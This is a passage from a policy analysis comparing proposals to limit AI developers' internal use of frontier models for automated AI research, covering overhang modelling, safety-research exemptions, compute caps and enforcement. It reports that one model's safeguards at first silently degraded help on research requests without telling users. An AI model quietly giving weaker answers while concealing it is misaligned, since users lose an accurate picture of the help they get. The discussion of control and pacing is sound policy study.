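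The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Its code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so whether it covers models that a company uses only in its own research is open to dispute. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it, but the developer's own researchers could still keep using the model.

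Chan and colleagues cite the two state laws and the EU code, and conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify what companies should report. They suggest considering standard reports on how developers divide research spending, which would reveal the research inference share. They also suggest that outside experts could evaluate models before internal use, or work inside companies as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. IFP instead wants companies to publish most of this information voluntarily, and would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that specify how models should behave.

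Two bills in the US Congress would require more reporting. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would make developers explain how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, comes closer to defining the activity that a limit would have to cover. It would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, but only if they did so "when unprompted". Staff usually tell research agents what to do, so a company might argue that even its most productive agents fell outside the definition.

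In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they describe as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development, which those laws do not require. They think such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The proposals side by side

The ban in *A Narrow Path*, Howard's rule, IFP's plan and Anthropic's wait might not restrict training or products, depending on how a regulator or company defined research. MIRI's agreement and Plan A restrict training as well as research, however research is defined.

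| Proposal or rule | What it limits | Who must comply | What it exempts | Does training continue? | Do products continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Use of AI to improve AI | AI developers | Research by people | Yes, without AI help | Yes |
| Superintelligence letter | Development of superintelligence | All developers | Everything short of superintelligence | Yes, up to that point | Yes |
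| MIRI researchers' agreement | Size of training runs; dangerous research | Member countries | Current, safe applications | Only below the limit | Existing ones |
| Howard's rule | The leader's use of its top model for frontier research | The company with the top-ranked model | Everyone else | Yes | Yes, and others must have access |
| Cap on gains (Chan and colleagues) | Capability gained per period | For policymakers to decide | For policymakers to decide | Yes, within the cap | Yes |
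| Plan A | Capability level; secret research; where research agents run | The US and China, then other countries | Ordinary use of approved models | Paused at first, then up to a rising ceiling | Yes |
| IFP's plan | Research activities past a risk threshold | Frontier AI companies | Applications and safety research | Yes, except for activities past a threshold | Yes, with encouragement |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Undefined | Yes | Yes |
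| Anthropic's wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Anthropic | Older models; uses other than improving capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | No cap on internal use; duties to assess and report risks | Frontier developers | In the EU, research before a model reaches the market | Yes | Yes, though the EU can restrict a model |

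## Objections to limiting internal use, and the replies

The main alternative to limiting internal use is capping a developer's total computing power. Critics of pacing object to both, but several of their objections are much stronger against one than the other.

### Stored-up progress

If a company keeps training models that its researchers may not use, it builds up unused research ability, and progress could leap when the limit ends. Writers on AI policy call this kind of stored-up progress an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which is about limits on training compute, rapid progress follows only if the policy ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it.

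Suppose a rule allows only today's models in AI research for two years. Call the progress a company makes in a year with these models one ordinary year. Suppose too that for each ordinary year a newer model is ahead of today's, it would add one ordinary year of progress per calendar year, so a model two ordinary years ahead would triple the pace. Without the rule, the company's models would be e^t − 1 ordinary years ahead of today's after t calendar years.

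The timing of a delay may matter more than its total length. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for spending as long as possible in a "critical window", the range of capability just short of serious danger, where preparation is most useful. In the example, the window runs from 2 to 5 years ahead of today at the ordinary pace of progress.

The rule could end all at once after two years or loosen gradually. In the gradual version, the best model allowed in research starts at today's level and improves by two years' worth of ordinary progress each calendar year.

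| | No limit | Limit ends at once | Limit ends gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace just after month 24 | 7.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Month the company enters the window | 13.2 | 24 | 24 |
| Months spent in the window | 8.3 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Month the company leaves the window | 21.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |

Lifting a limit on internal use all at once immediately triples the company's pace. But the models' capabilities don't jump, and at each level of capability the company moves no faster than it would have without a limit. The problem is that two years of restriction delay the company by only 11 months, all of them before the window. Lifting the limit gradually nearly doubles the time spent inside the window.

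A sudden end to the limit looks worse once new chips are counted. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the company enters the window with about three times as many chips as it would have had without the limit. If the extra chips made research 50% faster, the company would cross the window in five and a half months, which is faster than it would have without the limit. felipecalerof makes the same argument against six-month pauses in training, and recommends limits that rise at an adjustable rate and last until the company has crossed the window.

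The longer a limit lasts, the more unused progress accumulates, and the greater the reward for breaking it. But felipecalerof also mentions that weaker demand for chips might slow hardware improvement over several years, so less unused progress would build up.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes a rule that avoids concerns about an end date. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least a set time earlier, such as nine months. In the group's nine-month example, progress would still accelerate, but the pace would eventually grow about 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. The group acknowledges that much of the extra time would come at fairly low levels of capability, when it is worth least.

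Under a cap on total computing power, algorithms and chip designs would keep improving, so the first large training run after the cap ends could produce a model far more capable than any that people have tested. Under a limit on internal use, that model would already exist, and customers might have used it for months. This advantage only partly answers an objection from a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post, who said the nine-month rule would let capabilities build up without real-world feedback on alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. Customers can't discover how a model behaves when it helps to build its successor.

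### Lost safety research

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to do alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. A limit with no exemption for safety research would therefore gain time but remove most of the labour that could use it.

Anthropic's test of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one shows why limits on internal use need an exemption for safety research, and why that exemption is hard to write. Claude agents did this safety research far better than the two human researchers. But a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model well would also help a company train more capable models.

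The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. It would instead require each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research and publish the code and results. If a company used this share to improve capabilities, its rivals would also benefit without having supplied any of that computing power. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used it all for capabilities, and might rise to 25 percent.

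A company that had to publish everything might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, and would then learn less from them about the systems it actually runs. The group would let outside auditors approve redactions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, as long as companies still published any gains in capability.

The AI Futures Project combines the 25 percent with a rule that at least 70 percent of computing power must serve outside customers. The invented company with 100,000 chips would then have 70,000 for customers, 25,000 for published safety research and 5,000 for everything else, including training. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the chips, so it would account for half of the company's remaining effort on capabilities. If half of the safety work helped capabilities instead of a fifth,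 the total would be equivalent to 17,500 chips, still only about a third of the 50,000 the company now uses for research. This calculation does not include what rivals would learn from the published results.

Some advocates of restraint see little value in an exemption. According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather use the time gained by restraint to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, and doubts that countries could restrain AI development for that long.

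A cap on total computing power needs no exemption for safety work, since each company could choose how to divide its chips. But a company under commercial pressure might make most of its cuts in safety work. felipecalerof suggests raising the cap on research computing for companies with an approved plan for managing faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to do safety work.

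### Where AI research begins

Anthropic has already tried to draw this boundary for its customers with the classifiers on Fable 5. They cover the design of machine learning chips as well as the training of systems, according to the system card passage quoted in Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the classifiers would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At first the model gave weaker help on such requests without telling the user, but Anthropic made the restriction visible after complaints. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that AI researchers everywhere use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it is hard to tell which of them are building a competing model. Anthropic knows who is asking when the requests come from its own staff, but such requests must make up far more than 0.03 percent of their work.

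felipecalerof offers a broad test for a cap on research computing: a use counts if the company controls the computing power and the output benefits its research in some way. Five cases show how much this would cover.

An engineer may use the same general coding assistant to fix a billing page and a training program. A company could keep the assistant away from the files that control training and experiments, but a lot of code serves both research and products. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that a great deal of AI research amounts to software engineering. Barring AI from research code would therefore remove much of the help it gives.

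AI tools for chip design help produce better chips, which speed up AI research, and Anthropic's safeguards treat chip design as part of frontier development. But the users are often chip companies, which a rule on AI developers would not cover. If the rule is meant to slow the software feedback loop, it makes sense to leave chip design out of it, because a new chip takes years to arrive.

A model that writes practice problems for its successor contributes to AI research by almost any definition. A company could get around a limit on this by paying an outside firm to generate the synthetic training data, or by stockpiling it before the limit took effect. To prevent outsourcing under its rule on customers' share of computing power, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. This would close one way that products feed research.

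An automated grader, a model that scores answers during training, counts under felipecalerof's test even though it proposes no ideas and writes no code. Without one, developers could still train on mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers, but they would need people to grade most essays and advice.

If a model rewrites its own inference software and halves the compute needed for each answer, customers pay less, and the company can run twice as many research agents on the same chips. No inspector could classify this work by purpose, because it serves both customers and internal research.

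If models were not allowed to help with training at all, it could not continue in its present form. Developers would have to go back to human-written text, human graders and automatic checks. A narrower rule could let models supply data and grades within procedures designed by people, but forbid them to design experiments or write research code. Training could then continue, though agents that build whole practice environments would be a borderline case, because they produce data by writing code.

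The nine-month rule handles these cases better than a ban, because an older model could still grade answers, write data and fix code, though less well, and training would not stop. As the same commenter noted, the rule has its own boundary problem, which is deciding when training ends. This would be especially hard for a company that updates its models every week. Inspectors could count every update as new training, but the company would then have to leave a model's known faults uncorrected for nine months or stop using the model for research.

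A cap on total computing power avoids these problems because inspectors only have to count chips. A cap on research computing is a compromise. felipecalerof would estimate research use by subtracting customer use from the total, and would separately cap large training runs in case a company disguised research as customer use.

New monitoring technology may help enforce a compute cap more than a limit on internal use. IFP describes power meters that could distinguish training from inference, because training draws more power and its power use peaks at the same time across many chips. It is unclear whether the meters would work against a company that tried to fool them. Even a perfect meter could not enforce a limit on internal use, because a research agent and a customer's chatbot both run as inference, and an inspector would have to see what the agent was doing to tell them apart.

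### Who would gain

David Sacks and others suspect that leading companies want limits to hold back their rivals. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this an accusation rather than a proven motive.

A limit on internal use could unintentionally entrench a leader. A start-up with 50 researchers may need agents to compete with a company that employs thousands, so it would probably lose more if both lost their agents. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would instead bind the leaders and let others catch up, as felipecalerof says company-level compute caps do. That would reduce one company's power but leave more companies close to dangerous capabilities.

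The nine-month rule would apply to everyone. A follower could use the leader's older public models, so companies might end up doing research with models of similar quality. The leader would keep its advantage in chips, staff and customers. It could also keep part of its advantage in models by blocking research requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

Developers the rule doesn't cover are a harder problem. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) raises the possibility that the government could impose a speed limit on American companies while their Chinese rivals face none. The AI Futures Project replies that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Restraint would have this effect only as long as Chinese companies depend on American progress.

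Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped completely. If the leader's algorithms kept improving half as fast as the rival's, catching up would take almost four and a half years. A limit on internal use that left people free to do research would be closer to the second case.

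Better algorithms also weaken a compute cap, as they would weaken the training limit in the MIRI researchers' agreement. *The Closing Window* lists continued algorithmic progress and the spread of hardware among developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that without limits on research, people might one day train dangerous models on consumer equipment. Limiting internal use would slow algorithmic progress and so keep a compute cap effective for longer.

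The claim that rivals will never hold back may also be too pessimistic. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival is rushing, but raises it by 40 if the rival is waiting. Each country then has good reason to do what it expects the other to do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But a government that doesn't believe in the risk would rush anyway.

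Enforcement can concentrate power too. Carlsmith thinks that ensuring that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would take much more frightening surveillance than monitoring chips would. Within one country the danger is smaller, because a regulator can approve or stop projects without owning any AI, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. But a limit on internal use would still require auditors to read what research agents do and judge whether it falls under the limit. A government could more easily abuse that judgement than a count of chips to punish a company it disliked.

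The limit is clearly better than a compute cap at reducing one kind of inequality, AI companies' earlier access to new models. Under the nine-month rule, Anthropic's staff could not have used Mythos Preview for AI research until about late November, more than five months after the public got a model of the same class. The AI Futures Project calls this a negative gap between internal and public use. A compute cap would not change who gets access first. But neither measure would stop a company from using an unreleased model for cyber operations or persuasion, two of the uses that worry IFP.

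### Delayed medicine and science

If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, which compares these deaths with the risk of catastrophe. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people alive today only if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom uses an annual risk of death of 2.5 percent, so a delay must cut the risk by more to be worthwhile, and he concludes that delays of more than a few years rarely are.

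By this calculation, the 11-month delay in the two-year example would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points using Carlsmith's figure, or 2.3 using Bostrom's. Both thresholds are too high, because superintelligence probably would not end all deaths at once. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations. For humanity's survival, the relevant drawback of waiting is the risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 percent a year. Carlsmith thinks a delay of a few years could easily reduce the risk from AI enough to meet these thresholds, but a delay of decades might not. Whether a delay meets them depends on how much safety research people do in the meantime, so a limit that blocked such research would be hard to defend.

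Fist and Khan argue that slowing AI research need not slow science, because the chips and staff could go to wider use of existing models or to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is plausible for problems that current models can help with, but not for those that need better models.

Limiting internal use also wouldn't automatically shift computing power to customers. When OpenAI restricted Astra, training on its other models took up most of the computing power. The amount that could shift may also be small. If the invented company moved all 5,000 of its research inference chips to customers, it would have 10 percent more chips to serve them. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum would provide 40 percent more, but it would require cuts to experiments and training as well as research agents.

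Like IFP, many supporters of pacing expect paced research to be faster than today's. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball, who signed the open letter and has only a temporary slowdown in mind. It also quotes Samuel Hammond, who wants "buffers" between models because automated research could otherwise produce as large a jump every day as now takes three to six months. Pacing would delay cures a great deal compared with that forecast, but would still bring them sooner than research at today's pace.

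The objection that limits delay AI's benefits applies most strongly to a cap on total computing power. IFP criticises a proposed ban on new data centres because it would take computing power from every use of AI, including those that solve other problems. felipecalerof adds that it would restrict specialised scientific systems that pose little risk. A limit on internal use would not restrict those systems, and it would delay new treatments very little if AI speeds up research only slightly. A larger speed-up would mean a longer delay, but also more time gained for safety work.
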